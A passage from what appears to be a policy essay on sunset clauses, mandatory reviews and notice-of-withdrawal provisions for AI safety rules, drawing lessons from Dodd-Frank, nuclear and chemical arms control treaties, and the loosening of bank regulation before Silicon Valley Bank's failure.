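By 2018 Congress and the regulators had loosened much of Dodd-Frank, although the act had no general sunset clause. Coffee (2018), *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, presents this as evidence that the industry wins once the public loses interest. The loosening also weakens Romano's premise that crisis laws are hard to change. But it shows that permanent rules aren't safe either, since a legislature can repeal them whenever it has the votes. Coffee thought Europe was better protected because no single party can control the EU, but EU legislators amended the AI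 Act about two years after it took effect.

McDonnell (2013), in *Dampening Financial Regulatory Cycles*, takes a position between the two. McDonnell finds that American history best fits a pattern in which governments regulate too heavily after a crisis and loosen the rules too much during a boom. McDonnell therefore considers reviews useful, but writes that expecting Congress to renew "good but tough rules" during a boom "seems foolhardy". McDonnell would keep Romano's expert panel and criteria, have the panel propose amendments, and leave the law in force if Congress did nothing.

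Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, had already proposed a version of this in which Congress would have to vote on a reviewer's recommendation, but the programme would continue if the vote failed. He worried that under a sunset, a minority in Congress could block the vote and so end a programme that most members supported. Romano would deal with this by limiting debate, as Congress does for some budget bills. Drafters can also require a vote without setting an expiry date, as Breyer proposed, and still get much of what Romano wants from a sunset.

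Whether an AI safety rule survives its expiry date depends largely on who would fight to renew it. Intelligence agencies wanted to keep their surveillance powers and had the means to argue for them, and staff at state agencies facing a sunset review wanted to keep their jobs. But the companies that an AI safety rule restrains would often gain from its lapse, and the people it protects may not know it exists. The record of past sunsets therefore probably understates how often a sound AI safety rule would lapse.

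### Comparing the two errors

A simple calculation helps show what the choice depends on. Let p be the chance that the reasons for a rule have failed by the time of the review. If they have, let s be the chance that the rule survives under a review clause, and q the chance that it survives a renewal vote. If they still hold, let r be the chance that the rule lapses under an expiry date. Let L be the harm from losing a rule whose reasons still hold, and K the harm from keeping one whose reasons have failed.

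Assuming that a review never removes a sound rule, the expected cost of a review clause is

p × s × K

and the expected cost of a sunset is

(1 − p) × r × L + p × q × K

The sunset does better when

(1 − p) × r × L < p × (s − q) × K

If p is 0.3, r is 0.1, s is 0.6 and q is 0.2, the left side is 0.07 × L and the right side is 0.12 × K, so the sunset is better only if a wrongful lapse causes less than about 1.7 times as much harm as a wrongful retention. These numbers are illustrative, and the table shows how much the result changes when they do.

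| Situation | p | r | s | q | Sunset does better if L is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.7 × K |
| Reviews seldom lead to change | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 3 × K |
| Opponents can often block renewal | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 × K |
| The reasons seldom fail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 × K |
| Renewal is a formality | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 1.1 × K |

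The British record suggests that 0.6 is an optimistic value for s. A review removes a dead rule only if somebody carries it out, notices the problem and acts on it. If the chances of these three steps are 40%, 80% and 30%, the rule has less than a 10% chance of being removed, so s is about 0.9. Only the 40% is based on data, and it would be higher if late reviews were counted. For s to fall to 0.6, the chances would have to be about 90%, 80% and 55%.

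Removing classifiers that stop a model from helping with biological weapons could contribute to mass deaths if the classifiers still work. Keeping them after they have stopped mattering uses computing power and staff time and blocks some legitimate requests. L is probably many times K, so a review clause is the better choice in every row of the table. An expiry date suits a monthly reporting form that nobody reads, because losing the form by mistake does little harm and somebody can reinstate it. An expiry date also suits emergency powers, because keeping them too long can do serious damage.

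The calculation leaves out the chance that a review removes a sound rule. If that chance is t, r − t replaces r, which helps the sunset. It also leaves out repeated renewals, which count against the sunset. A sound rule with a 10% chance of lapsing at each renewal has only a 59% chance of surviving five of them. This matters for AI because its rules need frequent re-examination, and a rule that can survive a review every three months is unlikely to last long if it needs a new vote that often.

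People also act differently when an expiry date is near. A developer may put off building an expensive safeguard, hoping the requirement will lapse. Supporters of the rule may have to trade away parts of it to get it renewed. The formula does not account for either effect.

There is little reason to put an expiry date on a commitment whose main risk is becoming too lax. If a compute threshold no longer covers some dangerous models, letting it expire would still leave those models uncovered and would also free the larger ones it does cover. The expiry date would help only if the threat of losing the rule led legislators to negotiate a stronger one.

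### Defaults that put pressure on the right people

From 2010, Britain's coalition government required new regulations to have both a review within five years and an expiry date within seven. A department that wanted to keep a rule had a reason to review it, and two years to act on the result. Gibson and Kenche note that this incentive has limits, since ministers may not care about an expiry date that falls after the next election, and a popular rule may be extended without a review.

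Some drafters make a rule expire only if nobody reviews it by a deadline. This works when the reviewer wants to keep the rule, but a reviewer who wants to be rid of it can simply miss the deadline. A company with a safety commitment of this kind could end it by delaying its own review.

The consequence of a missed review should fall on whoever was supposed to do it. A developer could promise not to release a more capable model while a review of its safeguards is overdue. The commitment would stay in force in the meantime, and the company would have a commercial reason to finish on time. The developer might still rush the review, so an outside body should confirm that it answered the question posed in the review clause.

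Drafters can also attach the expiry date to an exception instead of the rule. If a regulator lets a developer skip a test because the model seems harmless, the permission could end after six months unless the developer supplies new evidence. If no one acts, the protection returns, so the party that wants the exception, which is usually well organised, has to make the case for keeping it.

### Review provisions in AI law

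The main AI safety laws in California, New York and the EU all rely on reviews, and none expires. The table sets out what they require. The New York entry covers the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act as the legislature passed it in June 2025, and the EU entry covers Article 112 of the AI Act as adopted in 2024.

| Provision | Reviewer | Deadline | Question | If nobody does the review |
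|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, definitions | California's Department of Technology | January 1, 2027, then yearly | Do the definitions still pick out frontier models and their developers? | The definitions stay as they are |
| SB 53, company frameworks | Each large developer | Yearly | Does the framework need updating? | The framework stays; a developer that breaks its own procedures risks a fine |
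| RAISE Act, safety protocols | Each large developer | Yearly | Do new capabilities or industry practices call for changes? | The protocol stays; the state can seek a fine |
| AI Act, Article 112 | European Commission | Yearly for banned practices and high-risk uses; August 2, 2029 and every four years for the whole Act | Should legislators amend the Act? | The Act stays as it is |

SB 53 is unusually specific about what the Department of Technology must consider: how early a developer can tell whether the law covers it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. These criteria are sensible for a definition, but they focus the department on frontier models, so it could miss an older ability that has spread to smaller ones. A legislator who wants the department's yearly report to cover such abilities will have to ask for that.

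SB 53 requires large developers to do more than review their frameworks. Each framework must describe how the company will revisit it and what will prompt an update. If the company makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law sets no standard for a good justification, so a company could cite commercial pressure and still comply. Because publication can follow the change, outsiders may be able to object only after the new version is in force. Still, the requirement creates a dated public record that critics can compare with the company's earlier reasons.

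New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. The amendments also created an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that will oversee large developers and report every year. A standing office can at least notice when a company skips its review, which a legislature is unlikely to do.

The more serious problem with Article 112 is timing. The Commission checks the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses every year, but the full evaluation is due only in August 2029. By then, if algorithms become 2.5 times as efficient each year, the compute threshold will be about 180 times too high for its original purpose. The Commission may lower the threshold sooner, but Article 112 sets no separate deadline for that decision.

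The Commission's power to change that threshold is itself temporary, but unlike most temporary powers, it renews by default. Article 97 grants it for five years from August 1, 2024 and extends it for another five unless the Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the end. The Commission has to report on how it has used the power nine months before the end. Legislators therefore get a scheduled chance to take the power back, and it doesn't lapse because someone forgot to renew it.

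The most prominent recent American AI proposal with an end date was a ten-year ban on states enforcing most of their AI laws, which the House of Representatives passed in May 2025 as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed the ban from the bill by 99 votes to 1. The ban would have lasted four times as long as ChatGPT had then existed, with no required review along the way. If its assumptions had failed in the second year, Congress would have had to pass a new law to end it early.

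## Commitments that depend on rivals: the record of arms control

A developer that restrains itself only if its rivals do the same has to plan for changes it can't control. Governments have faced this problem for decades in arms control, where they have tried fixed terms, scheduled reviews, notice before withdrawal, and technical lists that officials can change without reopening the treaty.

### Why rivals choose fixed terms

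The political scientist Barbara Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, argues that a fixed-term agreement can be more credible than a permanent one when nobody knows how the benefits will be distributed. A government that fears being stuck with a bad bargain may refuse to sign, or may sign and cheat once conditions turn against it. If the agreement ends in a few years, the government can tolerate complying until then and bargain for better terms afterwards.

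Koremenos's main example is a 1962 agreement in which governments set coffee export quotas to raise and steady the price. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers were growing fast and wanted room to expand. Both sides could accept the quotas because the agreement was temporary. Governments changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and over that period Brazil's share fell from 39.2% to 30.8%.

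Koremenos tested the argument on a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations' treaty collection, dating from 1925 to 2004 and covering economics, the environment, human rights and security. One set of coders judged what problems the governments faced, and another recorded the agreements' terms. In 60% of the agreements, governments faced high uncertainty about how conditions would develop or how the agreement would work, and these agreements were more likely to have a fixed term. In *(Re)discovering the continent*, the first chapter of a book on the same data, Koremenos reports that the typical agreement has a finite duration, as do just over half of environmental agreements and over 80% of economic ones.

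Many agreements also have other exits. Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, found that 19% of the 234 agreements in the sample had escape clauses, which release a party from an obligation in certain circumstances, and 70% had withdrawal provisions. Only 13 had no escape clause, withdrawal provision or end date.

Fixed terms may also make agreements easier to reach. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that negotiations took twice as long when the agreement had no fixed term. Some of that difference may arise because governments choose short terms for easier subjects.

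These studies are better evidence of how governments design agreements than of whether the agreements work. The coffee example also depends on every party wanting a successor agreement when the term ends. In *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), Koremenos points out that renegotiation is less useful when results vary for reasons unrelated to the agreement, because the parties learn little from experience. AI developers would often be in that position. After a year without a serious incident, they might not know whether their safeguards had worked or nobody had tried to cause one.

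All five arms control treaties in the table require a government that withdraws to give notice and state the "extraordinary events" that have jeopardised its supreme interests.

| Treaty and year it took effect | Duration | Scheduled review | Notice of withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1970 | 25 years, then a decision on extension | Every five years | 3 months |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | Every five years | 6 months |
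| Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty, 1992 | Unlimited | After 46 months, then every five years | 150 days |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | Unlimited | Every five years | 90 days |
| New START, 2011 | 10 years, with one extension of up to five | None, but a joint commission meets regularly | 3 months |

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

In the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise not to pass theirs on and to pursue disarmament. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted the treaty to be permanent, but West Germany, Italy and others did not want to renounce the weapons forever before they knew how the treaty would work. The negotiators settled on an initial term of 25 years, after which a majority of the parties would choose between extending the treaty indefinitely and extending it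 for one or more fixed periods. Because the parties could not choose to end it at once, the deadline was less dangerous than an ordinary sunset provision.

*The NPT in 1995* (Kimball and Rydell, 2020) describes how the parties agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely. Many non-nuclear states were disappointed with the progress on disarmament, and feared that permanence would let the nuclear powers keep their arsenals without answering to anyone. Indonesia and South Africa proposed attaching conditions. A Canadian ambassador described the aim of the agreement as "permanence with accountability". In return for indefinite extension, the non-nuclear states got a stronger review every five years and a list of goals, including a treaty banning nuclear tests by 1996. The Arab states got a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The conference then extended the treaty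 without a vote.

The parties have had less success with accountability. The same conference could not agree on a declaration about how the treaty had worked since 1990, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group. *Previous Conferences* (2026), from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, records that the 2015 review also ended without agreement on substance. Negotiators finished the test ban on time, but it has never entered into force. The non-nuclear states were in their strongest bargaining position just before they made the treaty permanent, and nothing happens to the nuclear powers when a review fails. A party that gives up an expiry date in exchange for reviews should first settle what happens if a review fails.

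North Korea is the only state to have announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It gave the required three months' notice in March 1993, then suspended the notice one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003, it revived the old notice and claimed that it needed to wait only one more day to withdraw. The UN Security Council, which must receive such notices, did nothing to stop the withdrawal, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

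### Ceilings for a bloc that dissolved

The 22 members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed the Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty in November 1990. To make a surprise attack harder, the treaty limited each alliance's members to a total of 20,000 tanks and 6,800 combat aircraft, among other limits. The Warsaw Pact dissolved less than eight months later, but the treaty's two groups stayed the same. When Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO in 1999, their tanks still counted towards the eastern ceiling.

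The parties to the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe tried to update it. At the first review conference, in 1996, they eased the limits on forces at Europe's northern and southern edges. At a summit in November 1999, they signed an adapted treaty that replaced the group ceilings with national and territorial ones. But it could take effect only if every party ratified it, and NATO's members refused until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova, as it had promised at the summit. Only Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine ratified it. Russia stopped implementing the original treaty in December 2007 and withdrew in November 2023, and NATO's members then suspended their own participation.

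The drafters based the treaty's definitions on the assumption that two alliances would go on dividing Europe. NATO's governments had a serious reason to withhold ratification, but because every party had to ratify, one dispute could block an update they had all signed. An AI agreement that set limits for a named list of leading developers could become outdated in the same way if one of them merged or a newcomer overtook them. Drafters can avoid this by basing each party's duties on what its models can do.

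### The ABM Treaty

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting their defences against ballistic missiles. They reasoned that if one side could shoot down the other's missiles, the other would build more. The treaty had no end date, and the parties reviewed it in 1977, 1982, 1988 and 1993. In the late 1990s, the Clinton administration sought an amendment that would allow a limited national defence, but Russia refused.

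In December 2001, President George W. Bush gave notice that the United States would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The United States said it needed missile defences because other states and terrorist groups were seeking weapons of mass destruction. It also argued that Russia was no longer an enemy. These changes since 1972 were real and explained why the United States wanted defences, but they did not show that Russia would no longer respond to defences by building more weapons. President Putin called the withdrawal a mistake but not a threat to Russia. In 2018, he presented a set of new nuclear weapons as a response to it. That may have been partly a pretext, but it suggests that the original reason for the treaty had not entirely gone.

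The notice period proved useful. Three weeks before the withdrawal took effect in June 2002, Bush and Putin signed a short treaty reducing their deployed strategic warheads. But the withdrawal also ended START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. Russia had ratified START II on condition that the ABM Treaty stayed in force, and the day after the ABM Treaty ended, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II. A developer considering withdrawing from a commitment should therefore find out which rivals have made their own promises depend on it.

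### New START's expiry

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers. In February 2021, two days before the treaty would have expired, the two governments used the only extension it allowed, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*.

On-site inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, according to The Republic, a newspaper. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START. Putin said Russia could not admit American inspectors while NATO openly sought its defeat in Ukraine, but Russia promised to respect the treaty's limits. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* reports that US officials later concluded Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024, but had "high confidence"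 that it had not done so on a large scale.

In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year, though without verification (Federation of American Scientists, *The Aftermath*). President Trump called this a good idea, but the United States never formally replied, according to Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (2026). The treaty expired on February 5, 2026.

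The next day Thomas DiNanno, the US official responsible for arms control, said that a treaty with only one nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026" because the United States now faced several, RFE/RL reported. By outside estimates, China's arsenal grew from about 240 warheads in 2010 to at least 600 in 2025. DiNanno also objected that New START left out shorter-range tactical weapons, of which Russia has many more than the United States. But the treaty had left them out from the start, so this was a complaint about the original bargain, not a case of erosion.

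The growth of China's arsenal was a reason to seek a treaty that included China, but the United States and Russia could have kept their limits while they tried. A defender of letting the limits expire could answer that the United States may need more deployed warheads to deter two large rivals at once, and DiNanno did mention the country's capacity to deploy more. Assessing that argument requires knowing how many more warheads deterrence would take and how Russia and China would respond.

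Nobody has replaced the treaty. On February 11 Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said Russia would keep to the treaty's limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed the above limits". China refused to join disarmament talks at that stage, arguing that the two larger nuclear powers should cut their arsenals first. In Shenzhen on November 19, the leaders of all three countries promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reported in December that there were still no negotiations.

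Jeffrey Lewis (2026), in *The 700 Club*, proposes that the United States, Russia and China each promise to stay at or below 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, to gain time for talks. None of them would have to cut anything, and they could count each other's launchers by satellite, without inspections. Lewis concedes that the old counting rules fit China badly, for instance because many of its silos are empty, and that the limit would not stop China from adding warheads.

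Washington and Moscow had done better when earlier agreements expired. When their first agreement limiting offensive missiles ran out in October 1977, each said it would keep to the limits while they negotiated another. They made a similar statement when START I expired in December 2009. Both times, they wanted a successor and were already negotiating one. Drafters can't count on that, so a fixed-term agreement should state that its limits continue for a set period after expiry while the parties negotiate.

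### The Chemical Weapons Convention's list

The members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have a simpler way to update part of their agreement, an annex that lists particular chemicals they must declare and open to inspection. Their central promise, never to develop, hold or use chemical weapons, is separate from the annex and applies to any toxic chemical intended for a prohibited purpose.

To amend the central promise, members must hold a special conference. A majority of all members must vote in favour, nobody may vote against, and all those who voted in favour must then ratify the change. The annex is easier to change. Any member can propose a change, and the organisation's director-general has 60 days to evaluate it. The executive council then has 90 days to make a recommendation. If the council favours the change and no member objects within another 90 days, it is approved and normally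 takes effect 180 days later. If a member objects, the full conference decides.

In March 2018, attackers poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal with a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England. Novichok agents were not on the Chemical Weapons Convention's list of controlled chemicals. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of them, and Russia, which Britain blamed for the attack, made a rival proposal. In November 2019 the convention's members adopted both proposals by consensus, Russia's in a revised form. The changes took effect in June 2020 and were the first to the list since the convention came into force.

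The attack was illegal even before the chemicals were listed, because the central promise did not depend on the list. The new entries brought the chemicals under the rules on declarations and inspections. Russia and Britain were in a bitter dispute about the attack, but agreement was easier because no government had to reopen the ban itself.

### Fundamental change of circumstances

International law also has a general rule for treaties whose circumstances have changed. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) lets a state withdraw from a treaty or end it if circumstances have changed fundamentally, but only under strict conditions:

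- The parties did not foresee the change.
- The original circumstances were an essential basis of their consent.
- The effect of the change is "radically to transform the extent of obligations still to be performed".

A state can't use the rule to leave a treaty that sets a boundary, nor can it use the rule if it caused the change by breaking its own obligations. Under Article 65, a state that invokes the rule must notify the other parties of its reasons and normally give them at least three months to object.

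The International Court of Justice has interpreted these conditions narrowly. In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a system of dams on the Danube. Hungary stopped work in 1989 and declared the treaty over in 1992, citing the end of communism, the project's poorer economic prospects and new knowledge about environmental damage. The court ruled against Hungary in 1997, finding that these changes did not radically transform what Hungary had to do. It also noted that the treaty already allowed the parties to adapt the project to new environmental knowledge.

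The argument has occasionally succeeded. The European Community suspended trade concessions to Yugoslavia in 1991 as the country broke apart in war, and in 1998 the European Court of Justice declined to overturn the suspension.

The standard is strict because circumstances always change, and if any important change released a state, a promise would last only as long as it was convenient. The court had already held in 1973, in a dispute over Icelandic fishing, that a change must make a party's duties "essentially different" from those it accepted. A heavier burden is therefore not enough, just as a rise in compliance costs does not erode the reasons for a safety commitment. The rule also gives parties a reason to write down their assumptions, since a party invoking it must show which circumstances its consent depended on.

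Governments leaving arms control treaties have seldom needed Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, because the treaties' own withdrawal clauses are easier to satisfy. The withdrawing government decides for itself whether extraordinary events have jeopardised its interests, but it has to give notice and state a reason. Drafters of AI safety commitments could combine the two approaches. A developer that wanted to drop a safeguard immediately would have to meet a strict standard like Article 62's, while one that gave notice would only have to identify the failed assumption and publish its evidence.

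### What AI developers can borrow

A notice period gives everyone else time to check the reasons for a change and prepare for it. Under California's SB 53, a developer can explain a change after making it, but under the arms control treaties the old obligations stay in force until the notice period ends. A developer could promise 90 days' notice before loosening a safeguard and none before tightening one. The delay would be wasteful if the old safeguard no longer did any good, but rarely dangerous, because the stricter rule would still apply.

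North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows a loophole in notice periods. A developer could announce a change to its commitments, suspend the notice one day before the change takes effect, and revive it a year later with only that day left to run. Drafters can prevent this by requiring the full notice period to restart after a suspension.

AI safety commitments could require a more specific statement of reasons than the treaties do. "Extraordinary events" can mean almost anything, and no treaty in the table lets an outside body reject a government's explanation. A developer that had published its assumptions could be required to name the one that failed. If the United States had done this in 2026, it would have been easier to separate the growth of China's arsenal from the old complaint about tactical weapons.

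The annexes to the Chemical Weapons Convention are the most useful precedent. One or more developers could state the central duty broadly, for example not to release a model that gives significant help to someone making a biological weapon. An annex would hold the tests, the list of dangerous topics and the required strength of the classifiers, which go out of date faster. However, someone could weaken the annex until the central duty meant little. The convention's drafters excluded some parts of its annexes, including the rules for inspections demanded by another member, from the faster amendment procedure. Drafters of AI commitments could let additions to the annex take effect within days but require the full notice period for deletions.

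### What doesn't carry over

Verification is much harder for AI than for arms. Governments can count missile silos and bombers by satellite, so Russia can tell fairly well whether the United States is still observing the limits that Lavrov made a condition of Russian restraint. International organisations also help monitor 63% of the disarmament agreements in Koremenos's sample, compared with less than a quarter of other security agreements. Satellite images can't show what a model can do, or whether a company is using a stronger one internally. Competitor clauses in company policies therefore depend on evidence that rivals can hide. Inspectors could check training compute, but only if developers let them in.

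An AI agreement would also need more parties than New START, which had two. The American case against that treaty was that two were no longer enough. An agreement among the largest AI companies would face the same objection as soon as an outsider caught up, and a company that publishes its model's weights can't take them back. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted with nearly 190 parties, but most of them promised not to acquire nuclear weapons they didn't have, while AI companies would have to limit products they already sell.

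The greatest difference is speed. The new entries on the chemical weapons list took effect 27 months after the attack in Salisbury, even under the convention's faster procedure. If METR's time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow about 180-fold in that time. Drafters of AI commitments can copy the separation between a central duty and its annex, but they need deadlines of days or weeks.

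Missile forces take years to build, which also makes a treaty's lapse less dangerous, because governments may have time to negotiate after it ends. Lewis points out that nine months after New START expired, the United States, Russia and China each still had fewer than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. When an AI safety commitment lapses, there may be less time, because a company can switch off a classifier in an afternoon.

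## Loosening a rule after a review: the record of bank regulation

After a review, officials may decide that a safety rule is stricter than necessary. In the decade after the 2008 financial crisis, American regulators relaxed their rules for medium-sized banks. Four large nonbank financial firms also left stricter federal supervision, one of them through the courts. One of the medium-sized banks failed in 2023, and regulators then had to determine how much the looser rules had contributed.

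### The $50 billion line

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 imposed "enhanced prudential standards" on every bank holding company with at least $50 billion in assets. The standards covered capital (the owners' money, which absorbs losses), liquidity (cash and assets a bank can sell quickly) and stress tests (estimates of how a bank would cope with a crisis). Congress wanted to limit the damage a large bank's failure could do to the rest of the economy, and it set the threshold by total assets, which are easy to measure.

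Critics thought size was a poor proxy for that danger. A $60 billion bank that mainly lent to local businesses was above the same threshold as JPMorgan Chase, which had more than $2 trillion in assets. Some regulators agreed. Daniel Tarullo, the Federal Reserve governor who then oversaw bank regulation, suggested in 2014 that $100 billion might be a better figure.

In 2018 Congress raised the general threshold to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve decide whether to apply the standards to banks between $100 billion and $250 billion. The Fed proposed sorting large banks into four categories, with lighter rules for the smaller ones. *US regionals may get $8 billion capital break in Fed proposal* estimated that banks would save $8 billion in capital and that mid-sized and small banks would also get $77 billion in liquidity relief. The Fed finalized the new system in October 2019. It had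 already raised its own threshold for closer supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion.

The critics were probably right that size is a poor proxy for risk, but that didn't justify raising the threshold. A poor proxy catches some harmless banks and misses some dangerous ones. Raising the threshold releases harmless banks, but also any dangerous ones of the same size. Legislators would make the same mistake if they raised a compute threshold only because training compute is a poor guide to danger.

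### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology companies and their investors. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as its customers deposited money they had raised, and it put most of those deposits into long-term securities. When interest rates rose in 2022, the securities lost value and customers began to withdraw their money. On March 9, 2023, they withdrew more than $40 billion, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day, for a total of about 85% of its deposits. California's regulator closed the bank on March 10.

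In a review published that April, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's directors and managers first. It also blamed its own supervisors, who had been slow to see the bank's weaknesses and even slower to make it fix them. The review found that the loosening had made the supervisors' work harder. Because the Fed had raised the threshold for closer supervision, the larger and more experienced team that handles big banks took over at least three years later than it otherwise would have.

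Some financial rules would also have been stricter. Before 2019, large banks had to hold enough easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. The Fed calculated that Silicon Valley Bank would have been about 9% short of this requirement in December 2022 and about 17% short in February 2023, so the bank would have had to act. It would also have had to subtract losses on some securities from its reported capital, which would have lowered that capital by $1.9 billion.

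The bank's growth made the problem worse. It crossed the $100 billion threshold in June 2021, but the rules gave it so long to adjust that its first official stress test wasn't due until 2024. Its new supervisors also inherited satisfactory ratings from when it was smaller, and found it awkward to downgrade the bank so soon. Grace periods like this would be far too long for AI, because at METR's latest rate, time horizons grow about a hundredfold in two years.

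### How much the loosening mattered

Reg Report's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023) quotes the Fed as conceding that the old, stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure", though they would probably have made the bank more resilient. The Fed also warned that it is hard to separate causes from a single event.

The figures support that caution. The old liquidity rule did not prepare banks to lose 85% of their deposits in two days, so making up a shortfall of 9% or 17% would not have stopped the final run on Silicon Valley Bank. It might have prevented the run from starting, because the bank would have had to raise money or change its investments months earlier. Even this is uncertain, because the old rule applied fully only to banks with at least $250 billion in assets or $10 billion in foreign exposure. Silicon Valley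 Bank had $212 billion in assets, so the rule would have fully applied only because of its foreign exposure, and the Fed acknowledges that the bank might have kept that exposure small to avoid the rule.

*A Mea Culpa From the Fed*, published by the American Action Forum, a think tank that favours lighter regulation, attributes the bank's failure to inflation and the Fed's own interest rate increases rather than to the 2018 law. Rising rates certainly caused the losses, but almost every American bank faced the same increases and very few failed. Rising rates therefore explain when this bank failed better than why it was so exposed.

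The Fed's claim about its supervisors' attitude is harder to test. Staff said in interviews that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before criticising them, although no written policy required this. bankregblog, in *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, called these conclusions the most interesting in the review and "the most nebulous". The supervisors had a motive to blame pressure from above. Michael Barr, who oversaw the review, had taken charge of supervision in 2022, so he was judging his predecessor's policy as well as his own staff.

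Some of the evidence for weaker supervision doesn't depend on people's memories of the mood at the time. Scheduled hours of supervision for Silicon Valley Bank fell by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020, partly because of the pandemic, while the bank was growing quickly. In 2021 staff told the bank to expect a memorandum of understanding, an informal enforcement action, about its information technology, but dropped the matter because they thought policymakers would not pursue it. The loosening probably made the bank's failure more likely, but nobody can say by how much. The weakened supervision may have mattered more than the change in the liquidity rule, since it affected the bank for years.

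### Misreading a calm period

Silicon Valley Bank exceeded its own limits on long-term interest-rate risk on and off from 2017, with little visible harm for about five years. The bank had not yet faced the conditions the limits were meant for, but an observer could have concluded that the limits were too strict.

A quiet period under a safety rule says little about whether the rule is needed, because a working rule and an unnecessary one both produce quiet years. Suppose that a rule is either useful or unnecessary, and that both are equally likely at the start. If it is useful, the chance of a crisis is 5% a year without it and 2.5% with it. If it is unnecessary, the chance is 1% either way. The probability of eight years without a crisis while the rule is in force is then

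0.975⁸ ≈ 0.82 if the rule is useful

0.99⁸ ≈ 0.92 if it is unnecessary

Eight years without the feared event raise the probability that the rule is unnecessary only from 50% to 53%. These percentages are invented, but the result will be similar whenever the event is rare. A developer that wants to relax its classifiers needs better evidence than the fact that nobody has misused its model. For example, it could show that hired testers still fail to get dangerous help from the model when the classifiers are switched off.

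### The annual review of designated firms

Non-bank firms also contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. The insurer AIG needed a rescue of about $180 billion after its financial products division lost heavily on derivatives, contracts whose value depends on other assets. Dodd-Frank therefore created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), made up mostly of the heads of financial regulators, and let it place individual non-bank firms under the Federal Reserve's supervision. To designate a firm, the council had to find that the firm's distress or activities could threaten US financial stability.

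The council looked for ways one firm's trouble could spread. Other firms might lose money they had lent to it, the firm might have to sell assets so quickly that prices fell for everyone, or it might stop providing a service that customers could not easily replace. The council designated GE Capital, AIG and Prudential in 2013, and later the insurer MetLife.

The Financial Stability Oversight Council had to re-evaluate each nonbank firm's designation as systemically important at least once a year, and rescind it if two-thirds of the voting members, including the chair, found that the firm no longer met the legal standard. Unlike the threshold for banks, this review allowed a firm to lose its designation by becoming less of a risk to the financial system. All four designated firms had lost the designation by the end of 2018.

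| Firm | How it left | Change at the firm | Change in the analysis or its legal standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetLife | Court ruling, March 2016 | Not the basis of the ruling | The judge found that the council had departed from its guidance and ignored costs |
| GE Capital | Unanimous vote, June 2016 | Assets down by more than half; short-term funding down 86% | Little |
| AIG | Vote of 6 to 3, September 2017 | Debt down 58%; assets down 9% | New estimates of policyholders' withdrawals |
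| Prudential | Unanimous vote, October 2018 | Debt down 30%; assets up 17% | New estimates of withdrawals; stronger state supervision |

### GE Capital reduces its risk

GE Capital, the finance arm of General Electric, was the clearest success. In 2013 the council worried most about GE Capital's commercial paper, short-term debt that a company has to keep replacing. GE Capital was the largest issuer in the country, and many money market funds held its paper. If GE Capital had run into trouble, savers might have rushed to withdraw from those funds.

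According to FSOC's *Basis for the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Rescission of Its Determination* (2016), the company then sold about $272 billion of assets. It cut its commercial paper from $43 billion to $5 billion, and by the end of 2015 no money market fund held any of it. It also gave up its American banks and stopped lending to American consumers. Each change addressed a reason the council had given for designating the company, so an outsider could compare the two documents and see why the decision had changed.

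Treasury Secretary Jacob Lew said the decision showed that designation was "a two-way process", according to FindKnowDo's *FSOC Rescinds "Systemically Important" Designation of GE Capital*. The prospect of release may have encouraged the company to shrink, but the four reasons it gave for selling were commercial, including good prices and the declining appeal of its business model. The case shows that regulators can recognise a real reduction in risk through a review, but it is weaker evidence that the review caused the reduction.

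### AIG, Prudential and a change of view

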